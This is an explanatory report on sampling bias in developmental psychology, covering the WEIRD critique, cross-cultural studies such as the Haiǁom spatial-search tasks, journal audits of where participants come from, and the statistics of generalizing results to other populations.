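# Sampling bias in developmental psychology and the limits of claims about universals

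## Samples, populations and claims about all children

Developmental psychologists study how minds and behaviour change with age, above all in childhood. They usually test or observe between a dozen and a few hundred children, then write about children in general. Sampling bias is the error that arises when the children in a study differ from the children the conclusion is about in a way that affects the result. Samples in this field are skewed towards North America and Europe, where most published studies recruit families but only a small minority of the world's children live. It is harder to say how much this distorts the conclusions, because some findings hold almost everywhere while others vary between societies, and researchers can't tell which kind they have from a study done in one place.

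### The hidden block

*The Persistent Sampling Bias in Developmental Psychology* (Nielsen, Haun and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which a child watches someone hide a block under one of several identical cups, then walks to a second table, where the same arrangement of cups faces the opposite way, and guesses where another block is. If the first block was under the cup on the child's left, the child may choose the left-hand cup again. Psychologists call this an egocentric strategy because it fixes a position relative to oneself. A child using a geocentric strategy instead chooses the cup on the same side of the surroundings, such as the northern one, which is on the right after the half turn. According to the paper, Western children use the egocentric strategy, while children in one southern African group tend towards the geocentric one. A researcher who had tested only the Western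 children would have reported their strategy as the way children in general search, and readers would have had no reason to object.

Haun, Rapold and colleagues (2006) reported the result in *Cognitive Cladistics and Cultural Override in Hominid Spatial Cognition* (Daniel Haun is an author of both papers). They tested 12 children and 12 adults in a Dutch village, and the same numbers among the Haiǁom, a hunter-gatherer people of northern Namibia. Each table held five cups, arranged like the five dots on a die. Each participant made 30 guesses, in three runs of ten, and each run had its own rule for where the second block would be. Nobody explained the rules or announced when they changed, so participants had to work them out from being shown the block's location after each guess. A blind guess would succeed one time in five. The percentages below combine children and adults, since age made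 no significant difference.

| Rule for the second block | Dutch, % correct | Haiǁom, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same position relative to the searcher's body | 82 | 21 |
| Same position relative to a landmark between the tables | 64 | 38 |
| Same position relative to the wider surroundings | 61 | 54 |

The Dutch found the egocentric rule easiest. The Haiǁom did no better than chance on it and did best with the geocentric rule. But the Dutch also scored a little higher than the Haiǁom on the geocentric rule, so Dutch people can search that way too. Haun and colleagues attributed the general Dutch lead to more formal schooling. Haun gave much the same reason in Scientific American's *Language May Override Innate Human Spatial Cognition*, saying that abstract tests are routine for Europeans but very strange to the Haiǁom. If so, comparing the two groups mixes up search strategy with practice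 at being tested, and it is safer to compare the rules within each group.

Haun and colleagues also ran a simpler task, with three cups in a row, on 12 German four-year-olds and 13 apes (orangutans, gorillas, bonobos and chimpanzees). As a group, the participants did better when the block kept its place relative to the surroundings than when it kept its place relative to their own bodies (about 50% versus 28%), and the team found no reliable difference between the children and the apes. The claim that Western children search egocentrically is therefore too broad, though it fits Dutch children aged eight to ten. Haun and colleagues conclude that humans share with other great apes an inherited preference for using the surroundings, which language and culture can override. This is a broad conclusion to draw from 25 participants. If they are right, people have to acquire the egocentric pattern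 that a European researcher would have taken for the human default.

Sceptics also suggested that such differences between societies may arise because, when a task has more than one reasonable answer, people simply do what seems fitting where they live, or what they think the instructions mean. Haun, Rapold and colleagues (2011), in *Plasticity of human spatial cognition*, tested this with Dutch and Haiǁom schoolchildren, who had to rebuild an arrangement of toys on another table after a quarter turn. The groups still differed when the arrangements became more complicated. The researchers then told each group to use the other's strategy. The children could not switch easily and did worse at the task when they tried, which should not have happened if they had merely misunderstood the instructions.

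### Samples and the people they stand for

A sample is the set of people a researcher studies, and the target population is the set of people the conclusion is supposed to cover. The same data from twelve children in a Dutch village could be used to support a claim about that village, the Netherlands, Western Europe or the human species, though the support weakens as the population widens. Researchers often don't state how far they are generalizing. *The Weirdest People in the World* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2009) observes that a typical psychology article describes a bias or a mental process and gives the participants' age and sex, without stating that it is about "humans".

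Most samples of children are convenience samples, meaning that researchers choose participants who are easy to reach, usually from families living near a university. This is understandable, because work elsewhere is more expensive and takes longer, and can require years of building trust with a community before anyone collects data. Nielsen and colleagues ask researchers with a narrow sample to acknowledge in print that the finding may be specific to it, but they do not ask every laboratory to work elsewhere.

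Henrich and colleagues introduced the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) for the societies most psychology participants come from. The term works better as a reminder of where samples come from than as a theory, because the societies outside it have no particular trait in common. Henrich and colleagues also warn against placing the world's peoples on a single scale from less to more WEIRD. The label also hides variety within rich countries. Cole and Bruner (1971), in *Cultural Differences and Inferences About Psychological Processes*, examined the view, then common in the United States, that poor children suffered from deficient mothering, which was judged by a white, middle-class standard.

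A rearing condition is a feature of a child's upbringing that may or may not affect development. Examples are a certain kind of mothering, a stable caregiver, free movement and being sung to.

Scaffolding, which is help fitted to a learner's current ability and withdrawn as that ability grows, will come up often in this report, partly because writers on education and machine learning both like the idea. The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in 1976, after studying how a tutor helped 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from 21 wooden blocks. The tutor let the children try for themselves and stepped in when they got stuck, which helped them achieve a result that the 1976 paper describes as "beyond [their] unassisted efforts". Pea, who was a student in Bruner's Oxford laboratory at about that time, stresses in *The Social and Technological Dimensions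 of Scaffolding* (2004) that the help is temporary. It would seem odd for a parent to keep structuring a task that the child could already do alone.

Pea also recalls that the Oxford group saw the mother-infant exchanges it studied as typical of "at least some families in Western societies", a modest target population. He complains that the word "scaffolding" has since stretched to cover almost any practice that improves someone's performance. In *Toddlers' guided participation with their caregivers in cultural activity*, Rogoff, Mosier and colleagues start from a broader claim, which they describe as true worldwide, that children learn through joint involvement with other people in activities their culture values. They look for both variation and similarity in this process. The evidence for their broad claim does not show that adults everywhere tutor small children step by step.

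### Correlation and experiment

Dutch speakers describe where nearby objects are with words like "left" and "right", while Haiǁom speakers nearly always use fixed directions like "north". Each group searches for hidden blocks in the way that matches its speech. This doesn't establish that language causes the difference, because no one assigned the children to their languages, and the two groups also differ in schooling, landscape, how they get their food, and much else. Based on studies in other places, Haun and colleagues favour language as the explanation, but they still call their own result a correlation.

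In an experiment, the researcher decides who gets which treatment, ideally at random. Chance then spreads people's other differences across the groups, so a large gap at the end probably comes from the treatment. In 1978 Wood and two colleagues ran such an experiment on scaffolding, comparing four ways of teaching children a construction task: demonstrating it, explaining it in words, alternating between the two, and "contingent" instruction, in which the tutor gives more help after a failure and less after a success. The children who received contingent instruction did far better. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds, randomly assigned to the same four conditions, and found no advantage for contingent instruction when the children afterwards worked alone. The new tutors followed the rule about as accurately as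 the old ones (69% against 70%), so careless tutoring is unlikely to be the reason.

Carl Hendrick, an education writer, suggests in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that small numbers may explain the 1978 result. The original experiment had eight children in each condition, and random assignment among so few can easily put the keenest ones together. The three other groups performed much alike in the two studies. Only the original contingent group stands out, and its children attempted the task far more often than their later counterparts. The failed replication removes the best-known experimental support for the rule, but it tested only one rule, with one puzzle and at one age, so scaffolding in some looser sense could still help children learn.

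Random assignment is easy to confuse with random sampling, but they solve different problems. Assigning 285 children to four groups by lot makes the groups comparable with each other, but it doesn't make the children more like children elsewhere. A flawless experiment on a convenience sample can therefore establish cause and effect in that sample without reducing uncertainty about the target population.

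Most questions about upbringing cannot be studied by random assignment. Researchers can randomly assign children to a tutoring session, but not to a mother tongue, a parents' divorce or ten years with an affectionate grandmother. So the usual study compares families that already differ. American research on the "word gap", for instance, starts from the finding that children in low-income homes hear less language, and less rich language, than children in wealthier ones. These families also differ in income, and probably in the parents' schooling, housing and the strains of daily life. Children also inherit genes from the parents whose speech they hear. If the children who hear more speech also have larger vocabularies, that alone cannot show how much extra speech would help. Researchers can randomly choose which parents are offered coaching, but such trials test a modest change to an ordinary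 childhood and provide little evidence about what happens when a condition is missing altogether.

A narrow sample also makes it harder to identify what causes a change in children, because conditions within one society tend to occur together. Nearly all American ten-year-olds have had about the same number of years in school, so a study of Americans will struggle to separate the effects of schooling from those of age. The psychologist Michael Cole and his colleagues went abroad partly to separate the two. According to *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, their work in Liberia had hinted that school teaches particular skills that happen to help on psychological tests, rather than raising general mental ability. But rural schools there were too new to provide enough people at each combination of age and schooling, and the team moved on to the Yucatán in Mexico.

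### From Samoa to WEIRD

Researchers have long tested claims about everyone against one well-chosen society. In 1925 the American anthropologist Margaret Mead went to Samoa to study adolescence. Many psychologists at the time held that turmoil in the teenage years was biological and therefore inevitable. In *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), Mead reported that Samoan girls grew up with little of it. Her argument was valid, because a single real exception is enough to refute a claim about all adolescents, but it depended on her description of Samoa being accurate. In 1983, after Mead's death, the anthropologist Derek Freeman published *Margaret Mead and Samoa*, which drew on years of his own work there and portrayed a society with strict sexual rules, a good deal of violence and many troubled adolescents. He later argued that Mead's informants had been joking with her. Other scholars have since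 accused Freeman of misusing his evidence, and people still dispute whether Mead had found an exception.

Later fieldworkers gave standard tests in many societies. In the 1960s a team of anthropologists and psychologists led by Marshall Segall tested children and adults on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. As Henrich and colleagues retell it, American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari hardly saw an illusion at all. *Culture and Cognitive Development* (1983), a long handbook review, covered the growing body of this work, with separate treatments of town and country life, contact with the West, and schooling. Mainstream psychology mostly carried on as before. In 2008 the American psychologist Jeffrey Arnett found that 96% of participants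 in studies in leading journals came from Western industrialized countries, home to 12% of the world's people. Some psychologists replied that findings from one group often carry over to others, particularly for basic processes. Henrich and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2010, answered with a review of comparative studies. They also made a claim that could not be drawn from Arnett's figures, that WEIRD participants are often at the far end of the human range and so are an especially poor stand-in for the rest. They expected to find many similarities between peoples, but doubted that anyone could yet identify them from such samples.

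Parents may receive advice based on research on families unlike their own. Nielsen and colleagues give the example of divorce, whose effects on children differ between cultures and income groups. An aid programme that takes one society's style of attentive mothering as the standard may "correct" caregivers who are raising their children well in a different way. People who compare training an AI system with raising a child take their premises about what children need from this same literature, so their premises are also affected by the flaws in its samples.

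## Which children are studied

To support their call for change, Nielsen and colleagues examined every paper that three leading journals, *Child Development*, *Developmental Psychology* and *Developmental Science*, published between 2006 and 2010. They excluded meta-analyses to avoid counting participants twice, and recorded where the participants in the other 1,582 papers came from. The United States appeared in 912 papers (58%), and adding the other English-speaking countries and the rest of Europe brings the figure to about 91%. Central and South America, Africa, Asia and the Middle East, where about 85% of the world's people live, together appeared in 112 papers. Ten papers had participants from Africa, fewer than the 23 that studied non-human primates.

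Arnett's review of psychology journals came out in 2008 and the WEIRD paper in 2010, so most of these papers were written too early to take either into account. Nielsen and colleagues therefore also compared 2008 with 2015. The underrepresented regions' share of papers fell from 8.3% to 7.6%, or about 30 papers in each year.

A later count found a similar pattern. In *Ethical and Epistemic Costs of a Lack of Geographical and Cultural Diversity*, Singh, Basnight-Brown and colleagues compared 2011 with 2021 in five journals, the same three and two others. They mapped 410,141 participants from 575 studies in 2011 and 2.4 million from 756 studies in 2021. The Indian subcontinent and a few countries in Africa and Southeast Asia were somewhat better represented by 2021. North America and parts of Europe still dominated, and the regions where most of the world's children live had the fewest participants.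 Close to 90% of children grow up in low- and middle-income countries. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their map may understate recent change because publication takes years. They also deliberately chose general journals, and expect that specialist ones such as the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology* would look very different.

Comparisons between countries rose by 88% over the decade, though the number of studies of all kinds rose by about a third, which may account for some of the increase. Comparisons of a high-income setting with a low-income one grew the most. Often a team tests whether a result that is well established among American children also holds in a remote rural community.

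A count of the findings that have been replicated across cultures would be more useful, but nobody seems to have published one for developmental psychology. A cross-cultural replication repeats a study in a society that differs from the first in ways that could affect the result. The closest substitute for a count is the record of ManyBabies, a consortium founded in 2015 in which laboratories around the world run the same infant study together. According to *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, it has grown to more than 800 researchers in over 50 countries, and some of the findings it tested replicated well while others did not. This is a large advance on one laboratory testing a few dozen babies, but laboratories in different countries may well recruit similar families, so the babies' upbringings may vary less than the number of countries suggests.

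The most recent audit, *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026), examined 661 quantitative papers published between 2021 and 2023 in five journals of the British Psychological Society. The society's developmental journal accounted for 94 of the papers and 116 samples. Western countries supplied 63% of those samples, Asia 14%, Latin America 9%, Eastern Europe 3%, and Africa and the Middle East 2% each. The remaining 8% had no stated country.

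### Papers, samples and participants

The fall from 91% to 63% is not clear evidence of progress, because the two teams used different journals and counted differently. Petrutiu and colleagues separated Eastern Europe from the West, whereas Nielsen and colleagues grouped all of Europe together. Petrutiu and colleagues also suspect that many of the samples with no stated country are Western, because people tend not to describe groups they regard as the norm. Counting Eastern European samples and those with no stated country as Western raises the 63% to 74%.

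They also counted a study once for every country in it, so a paper comparing ten countries counted as ten samples. In the developmental journal, Latin America has ten samples but only two first authors. One or two big international projects could account for most of the ten, and a reader who saw only the percentage would get too favorable a picture of Latin American research.

Counting participants causes a different problem because one paper in Nielsen and colleagues' survey used data on all 654,707 births in Sweden from 1983 to 1991. They left that paper out of their participant totals, and the shares below are calculated from those totals.

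| What is counted | United States | Latin America, Africa, Asia and the Middle East |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 58% | 7% |
| Participants, without the Swedish births | 69% | under 3% |
| Participants, with the Swedish births | 40% | under 2% |

With the Swedish paper included, Sweden supplies more children than the United States, and most participants come from outside the United States. Leaving the paper out was sensible, because a single paper would otherwise distort the picture of which children the field studies. The maps for 2011 and 2021 may have the same weakness. The average study had about 710 participants in 2011 and about 3,200 in 2021. Laboratories surely did not start testing four times as many children each, so a few enormous surveys or registers probably explain much of the rise, and a map of participants will partly show which countries keep such records.

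For claims about children in general, counting papers is more useful than counting children. Another hundred thousand Swedish births would make an estimate for Sweden more precise but add no information about Senegal. Counting papers is still a rough guide, because fifty papers from one city count as fifty even though they all describe the same place.

Researchers on child language can measure diversity more directly, by counting the languages studied. Kidd and Garcia (2022), in *How diverse is child language acquisition research?*, coded 45 years of articles in the field's four main journals. In a later reply to commentators, *Where to from here* (2022), they put the total at about 103 languages, with a heavy skew towards English and other Indo-European languages. The world has some 7,000 languages, so the journals have covered about 1.5% of them. Those 103 languages must be spoken by far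 more than 1.5% of children, because most languages have few speakers, but a language is counted even if only one paper has studied it. The count also doesn't show how often researchers study children who grow up with two languages. *Diversity in bilingual child language acquisition research* (2022), a commentary that draws on work with Thai and Thai-English children, calls for researchers to include them. Kidd and Garcia add that languages are dying so fast that the next 50 years are the last chance to record how children learn many of them.

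### What the counts miss

Most of these audits record countries, which indicate only roughly how children live, but the original papers often lack better information. Singh and colleagues found that articles rarely described participants' cultural background, and at most gave the place of testing. An earlier audit they cite covered 1,682 articles on infants from 2011 to 2022, with about a million babies, and found the same under-reporting throughout. *Generalizability of developmental EEG* reviews studies that recorded electrical brain activity from children's scalps, and concludes that most did not fully report basic facts about the children other than their sex. Studies from 2023 were no better than older ones.

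Petrutiu and colleagues probably overstate how often the British developmental journal reports socio-economic status. They report that 97% of its samples came with some information on it, against 27% across all five journals, but their counts for the five journals add up to 407 and their stated total is 343. The total would be right if the developmental journal's count were 49 instead of 113, which would make its share 42%. Since 113 is also that journal's count for gender, someone probably copied it into the wrong column. Even a correct figure would overstate how much readers learn, because an author can describe a whole sample as "predominantly mid- to high SES", a phrase that Singh and colleagues single out as nearly useless for analysis.

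The families who take part are also unusual within their own countries. Stengelin (2026), in *Some culture is hiding in plain sight in research on child development*, describes them as mostly white, urban and upper-middle-class, with highly educated parents. This is partly self-selection, since such parents are more willing to travel to a laboratory or stop for a researcher at a science museum. Researchers narrow the sample further when they accept only children who speak one language at home, which excludes many immigrant families. An "American sample" may therefore poorly represent even American children.

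Finally, a count of countries doesn't show which topics researchers tested widely. In the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Representing babies in science*, an infant researcher recalls working in a state that was more than 95% white and finding it easy to justify samples with a similar makeup. The work was on basic visual processes, which were generally assumed not to vary with race or ethnicity. If one group of six-month-olds could remember a face after 20 seconds, the finding was taken to apply to six-month-olds in general. Singh, Rajendra and Mazuka (2022) point out in *Diversity and representation in studies of infant perceptual narrowing* that researchers have also presented perceptual narrowing, the process by which infants' hearing gradually adjusts to the sounds of their own language, as universal.

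When a topic seems innate, studying it in other cultures seems unnecessary, and the lack of contrary evidence then makes it seem more innate. It is less clear how common this pattern is. In *Culture ignored*, Pope, Stengelin and colleagues predicted that researchers would be less likely to study culture alongside topics they regard as innate, and examined 2,698 articles from 2016 to 2020. In their preliminary results, articles on language, and to a lesser extent on social development, were more likely to include a cultural variable, while those on biology and atypical development were less likely. This loosely fits the prediction, but researchers studying a rare disorder might not compare cultures for other reasons, such as the difficulty of finding enough children.

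### The case of object permanence

Object permanence is the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided its development into stages, and testers can place an infant on his scale by hiding a toy in increasingly difficult ways. At one stage, the infant finds a toy under a cloth but keeps looking there after seeing the tester move it under a second cloth. Near the end of the scale, the tester hides the toy in a box, slides the box under a cloth, leaves the toy there and shows the infant the empty box. To pass, the infant has to work out that the toy is under the cloth.

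Singh and colleagues chose object permanence as a "particularly striking example" of untested universality. Textbooks treat it as a milestone that every infant reaches, and researchers have tested it in scrub jays, squirrel monkeys, giraffes, dogs, magpies and parrots. Yet Singh and colleagues knew of no published study from a traditional, small-scale or rural human population. The gap matters because an infant surrounded by toys might learn about objects differently from one who seldom handles manufactured things.

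The claim is wrong, because infants in three Baoulé villages in the Ivory Coast, where people lived mainly by subsistence farming, did acquire object permanence. In *Early Moderate Malnutrition and the Development of Sensori-Motor Intelligence*, Dasen, Lavallee and colleagues (1977) followed 56 of these infants, testing them every three months for a year. The infants sat on their mothers' laps while local assistants presented the objects. The first of the seven tasks tested object permanence up to its final stage. The researchers wanted to know whether poor nutrition slowed infants down, and found that it did on some tasks, usually by a month or two. But all the children reached the final stage by about 22 to 26 months, and both the well-nourished and the undernourished infants were generally ahead of the French norms for the test. The comparison with France is rough, because different people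 collected the French norms under different conditions.

There is also evidence from Guatemala, where Lester, Kotelchuck and colleagues gave an object-permanence test to 42 infants from poor families in Antigua, a town of about 20,000 (*Separation Protest in Guatemalan Infants*, 1974). At nine months, 11 of the 12 infants were at the third or fourth of Piaget's six stages. At 24 months, five out of six had completed the test. Antigua is not a village, so this study alone does not contradict Singh and colleagues. But Psychologie Aktuell's *Cross-Cultural Study of Infants and Toddlers* quotes the psychologist Alice Sterling Honig, who describes village infants near Lake Atitlán passing such problems in a fixed order.

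Elizabeth Spelke, who co-wrote the Antigua study, is now the best-known defender of the view that all infants are born with knowledge of objects. Singh and colleagues accuse her, among others, of ignoring how narrow the evidence is. Researchers in the field had produced broader evidence themselves, but it was easy to lose track of. The Baoulé paper appeared in a child-health journal under a title about malnutrition, and the book on the project, *Naissance de l'intelligence chez l'enfant baoulé de Côte d'Ivoire* (1978), is in French.

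A smaller gap remains because these studies used search tasks, in which the infant has to reach for something. Much of the modern evidence for very early object knowledge comes from experiments that measure how long infants look at an event, such as an object seeming to vanish. These experiments suggest that months before babies can search for hidden objects, they expect objects to persist. The Baoulé results do not test that claim, and results from a handful of societies cannot establish what happens in all societies. *Development of cognition in corvids*, a review of crows and their relatives, still gives 8 to 12 months as the typical age at which "human children" find a fully hidden object, without stating which children.

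### Objections to the WEIRD label

Some of the strongest critics of narrow sampling want psychologists to stop sorting samples into WEIRD and non-WEIRD. *Global Science Requires Greater Equity, Diversity, and Cultural Precision* (2023), an Association for Psychological Science essay by Singh, Killen and Smetana, makes this case at the greatest length. It draws on Sakshi Ghai's 2021 argument that people imagine non-WEIRD countries as uniformly poor, small in scale and short of schooling, a description that does not fit Seoul or São Paulo.

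The essay's more serious complaint is about research design. A team compares one WEIRD sample with one non-WEIRD sample, finds a difference and attributes it to culture. But the two groups differ in dozens of ways, and the label doesn't identify which of them is the cause. The comparison of Dutch and Haiǁom search strategies mostly avoided this problem because the researchers had a specific factor in mind, language, and could look for it elsewhere. Singh, Killen and Smetana have the same doubts about "Global North" and "Global South", and about any other scheme that divides the world in two.

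Stengelin accepts much of this but still finds the label useful, because the societies that developmental psychologists usually study resemble one another in ways that matter for children and go well beyond the five traits it names. Parents have their first child late by world standards and bring up one to three children in a small household, without many relatives around. Most children enter daycare as toddlers. Adults talk to babies face to face, pay close attention to their wishes and feelings, and surround them with objects designed for children. Some wealthy East Asian societies share many of these features, which suggests that being Western is not always the important trait.

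Stengelin also makes clear that these societies vary. The United States, Britain and Australia top world rankings of individualism, while Germany, the Netherlands and Canada rank well below them. Americans are more religious than most Europeans, and their incomes are more unequal. Parental leave and the usual age for starting daycare also vary between rich countries, and both could easily affect what a psychologist sees in a two-year-old.

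Another practical advantage of the label is that it at least gives American samples a description. Authors normally name the culture of a Kenyan sample but not that of an American one. Petrutiu and colleagues call the 2010 paper a wake-up call and note that other works have cited it more than 17,000 times. Audit results hardly changed, so many researchers who noticed the paper seem to have kept studying the same populations, but a more exact term would probably not have got the same attention.

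It seems reasonable to use WEIRD for the societies that researchers oversample, and to avoid "non-WEIRD" as the name of a kind of child. A researcher who thinks schooling or household size explains a result would do better to measure that factor.

### Why the skew persists

The simplest explanation is that studying local children is easier. A university laboratory already has testing rooms, trained staff and a list of local families who have agreed to take part. A researcher who spends three years earning a distant community's trust will publish less during that time. Stengelin adds that few psychologists receive any training in cross-cultural work, so even willing researchers may not know how to begin. He also points out that plenty of findings still need repeating in the places they came from. For example, a repeat of the 1978 tutoring experiment failed to reproduce the original result,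 and it required no travel to a remote village.

Another reason is that researchers tend to study people near them. In 1,691 papers from 2006 to 2010, Nielsen and colleagues found that 61% of first authors were at institutions in the United States, 20% in other English-speaking countries and 15% in the rest of Europe. Two worked in Central or South America and none in Africa. In management research, *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World* similarly reports that authors from underrepresented regions often took their samples from home. If developmental psychology works the same way, having more African authors would lead to more studies of African children.

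Many studies of children in poorer countries have no author who works there. In *Reframing representative science*, Robbins and O'Connor reviewed 2,754 articles from 2005 to 2023, concentrating on studies of children in the Global South, and calculated the share of each article's authors who had an affiliation in the participants' own country. The average was 29%, and in 38% of the studies it was zero. Single-culture studies averaged 55%, but cross-cultural studies, the type that has grown fastest, averaged only 15%. The results are preliminary, and affiliation is an imperfect measure because it would miss a Ghanaian psychologist at a London university and count a British one who had moved to Accra. Still, the share showed no significant change over the period, even though several of the journals had changed their editorial policies.

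Psychologists in poorer countries face obstacles long before they submit a paper. The editorial *Research priorities concerning formal and informal learning in low- and middle-income countries* lists a few, such as electricity for only part of the day and governments that block the internet. Universities may be unable to pay for journals or data analysis software. Nielsen and colleagues add that people who read English with difficulty can miss current research, which puts them at a further disadvantage when they submit a paper that seems out of date.

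Once a paper is submitted, reviewers may regard its sample as a flaw. Singh, Killen and Smetana, in the Association for Psychological Science essay, describe reviewers who ask for a "control" group from somewhere like the United States, or who suggest sending the work to an "international" journal. Reviewers seldom ask American authors to add a control group from a country like Kenya. The request can also be impossible to meet, because the team probably can't afford a second sample in the United States.

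*Unique Challenges Faced by Global Developmental Scientists During Peer‐Review* (2026) offers some evidence for these stories from a survey of 229 developmental scientists who work outside the United States or study children there. Many had received comments that questioned or downplayed the global side of their research, including demands for excessive justification of the sample and for new comparison groups. However, people with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and without a matching group of researchers who study American samples, it is hard to tell how much of this criticism reviewers would make of any study.

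The participants also said they felt a need to change or tone down these parts of their papers more often than anyone asked them to. They may be responding sensibly to past reviews, or they may expect more hostility than they would meet. Either way, some authors are making their samples less noticeable before peer review, and an audit of published papers cannot detect that or count the studies that researchers decided not to attempt.

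## When an unrepresentative sample gives a wrong answer

None of these audits shows that any particular finding is wrong. An anatomist can count the chambers of the human heart using bodies from one town, because the number is the same in every town. A skewed sample gives a wrong answer about an effect only when the size of the effect depends on some other factor, which psychologists call a moderator, and that factor is more or less common in the sample than in the target population. Suppose bedtime reading helped a child without siblings more than a child with five. Family size would then be a moderator, and a study of small families would make reading look more useful than it is for most of the world's children.

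### How large the error is

Suppose the moderator sorts children into groups. To get the average effect in a sample, multiply the effect in each group by that group's share of the sample, then add up the results. The average for the target population works the same way, using the target's shares. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the error:

*error = the sum over all groups of (effect in the group) × (share in the sample − share in the target population)*

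In an invented example, a parenting practice raises children's language test scores by 6 points in group A and lowers them by 2 points in group B. Nearly all the children in the study belong to A, while most of the world's children belong to B.

| | Share in group A (effect +6) | Share in group B (effect −2) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 95% | 5% | +5.6 |
| World | 15% | 85% | −0.8 |

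If a practice raises scores by 6 points in group A and lowers them by 2 points in group B, its average effect depends on the share of each group. Researchers whose sample is 95% group A would report an average gain of 5.6 points, but in a population that is 15% group A, the practice causes an average loss of 0.8 points. With only two groups, the error is the gap between the effects (8 points) multiplied by the gap between group A's shares of the sample and the population (0.80), or 6.4 points. There is no error if either gap is zero. If group B gained 5 points instead of losing 2, the error from the same sample would be only 0.8 points. Researchers can measure the gap between the shares by auditing journals, but they have to study group B to learn the gap between the effects.

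The worldwide average, a loss of 0.8 points, may not be what anyone needs either, since no group in the example changes by that amount. For an aid agency that works only with group B, the right figure is −2, and the published result is off by 7.6 points.

Researchers can sometimes correct the error by reweighting, which means estimating the effect in each group separately and then weighting each estimate by that group's share of the target population. In the example this gives the correct value, −0.8, but the estimate is much less certain. Suppose the study was a trial with 400 children, that half the children in each group received the practice, and that test scores have a standard deviation of 15. Only 20 of the children belong to group B, and the corrected estimate depends mostly on them. Its 95% margin of error is about 11 points, compared with about 3 for the uncorrected estimate.

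Reweighting can't help if the sample contains nobody from group B. The researchers have an estimate of +6 for group A, but their data are equally compatible with any guess about B. Reweighting also requires the B children in the sample to resemble those outside it. The children of immigrants to Boston, for example, may differ in many ways from children in the country their parents left. Other researchers can't correct a published result unless the article describes who took part, and many articles on children don't.

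### Carrying a result to another population

Often nobody from the target population took part in a study, so researchers have to work out whether a result from one place will hold in another. Statisticians call this the problem of transportability. Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath (2022), in *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability*, show psychologists how to approach it with causal diagrams. Arrows in these diagrams run from each cause to its effects, and the researcher marks where the two populations differ. The positions of those marks determine whether the result can be applied to the target population and what adjustment it needs.

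Suppose bedtime reading improves vocabulary more when the parents have had more schooling. If two countries differ only in parents' schooling, a researcher can estimate the effect at each level of schooling in the first country, then weight the estimates by how common each level is in the second. This requires only a household survey in the second country, provided the first has parents at every level. But if the countries also differ in some unmeasured way that changes the effect, such as how many other people talk to the child during the day, someone has to measure the effect in the second country. Even conspicuous differences between the countries don't matter if they don't change the effect.

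The same diagrams can represent a failure of measurement equivalence, which occurs when a test does not measure the same thing in each group. In the hidden-block task, for example, the Haiǁom's lack of practice with abstract tests would appear as an arrow from the society directly to the score.

A diagram's accuracy depends on the knowledge used to draw it. Leaving out an arrow means claiming that a certain influence doesn't exist, and data from the first country often can't show whether that is true in the second. But critics can see the claim and dispute it. Rohrer, Schmukle and McElreath complain that psychologists usually leave such assumptions unstated and then list possible flaws afterwards. *From Experiments to Policy Insights* (2025) offers software and a step-by-step guide for the easier case where participants come from within the population a policy is meant to serve.

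A study's target population does not have to be everyone. Bulbulia wants researchers to generalize wherever they can, but points out that those studying care for the elderly have no reason to recruit young children.

### Berlin and Delhi

Real practices may also help one group and harm another, as the invented one did. In 2012 Schröder and colleagues published a comparison of mothers and infants in Berlin and Delhi. According to Singh and colleagues, the same style of mother-child interaction predicted better language development in Berlin and worse in Delhi. All the families were urban and middle-class, and the researchers matched the two groups on the mothers' education, so wealth or schooling is unlikely to explain the reversal. In both cities, children who were well attuned to the local way of interacting tended to do better.

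Singh and colleagues do not report how many families took part or how strong either correlation was, and in small samples two weak correlations can have opposite signs by chance. The study also did not assign mothers to a style, so the style may not cause poor language in Delhi. Mothers there may instead turn to it when a child is slow to talk. The study is a good reason to doubt that advice based on Berlin families would help in Delhi, but only a trial in Delhi could show that the advice does harm.

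Singh and colleagues describe another reversal, drawn from a review of many studies. In high-income countries, children from richer families are generally less likely to be overweight. In low-income countries they are usually more likely to be, perhaps because poor households there are short of food, or because people see larger bodies differently. A health ministry in a poor country that relied on American or European findings might aim a campaign against childhood overweight at the wrong families.

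### Basic processes

Haeffel and colleagues argued in a 2009 reply to Arnett that findings often generalize from one group to another, particularly for basic processes. If this is true of a given process, its effect is about the same in every group, so the makeup of the sample hardly matters.

Researchers can't easily tell which processes are basic. Haeffel and colleagues defined basic processes as those "shared by all humans at appropriate developmental levels", and gave perception and learning among their examples. Any process that meets this definition will generalize, but a researcher who has studied only Americans can't tell whether a process meets it. Nielsen and colleagues reply that psychologists have usually assumed such universality without documenting it. They add that the paper Haeffel and colleagues cited in support was about whether laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory,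 not whether they hold for other peoples.

Vision may offer the best defence of narrow samples. The Müller-Lyer illusion, which San foragers hardly seemed to see in the 1960s, long served as evidence that culture affects even how people see lines. One explanation was that people learn to see the illusion by growing up among buildings with straight edges and corners. Amir and Firestone have since drawn attention to studies in which other animals see it too. Inzlicht, in *Keep Cognitive Psychology WEIRD*, concludes that the illusion comes from visual processing shared across species, and says that reported cultural differences in other illusions also look overstated on re-examination. The animal studies make it unlikely that people need a particular culture to see the illusion at all. But they don't show whether everyone sees it equally strongly, and if its strength differs between cultures,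 a narrow sample would still be misleading.

### Studies that are not meant to generalize

The psychologist Douglas Mook made a different defence in 1983, arguing that many experiments are not meant to estimate anything about a population. Sherman (2024) updates this argument in *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*. Some studies are existence proofs, which aim to show only that something can happen. If a few six-month-olds can remember a face, for instance, then human infants are capable of it at that age, and an unrepresentative sample does not weaken that conclusion.

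Other studies test a theory's prediction. Sherman's example is the theory that people rely more on stereotypes when their minds are busy. If the theory is true, students who count backwards by thirteens while forming an impression of someone should stereotype more than students who form an impression without counting. Sherman compares this to research on cells in genetically identical mice, where nobody asks whether the animals represent all mice. He accepts that researchers need to test a treatment or programme on a sample that represents the people who will receive it.

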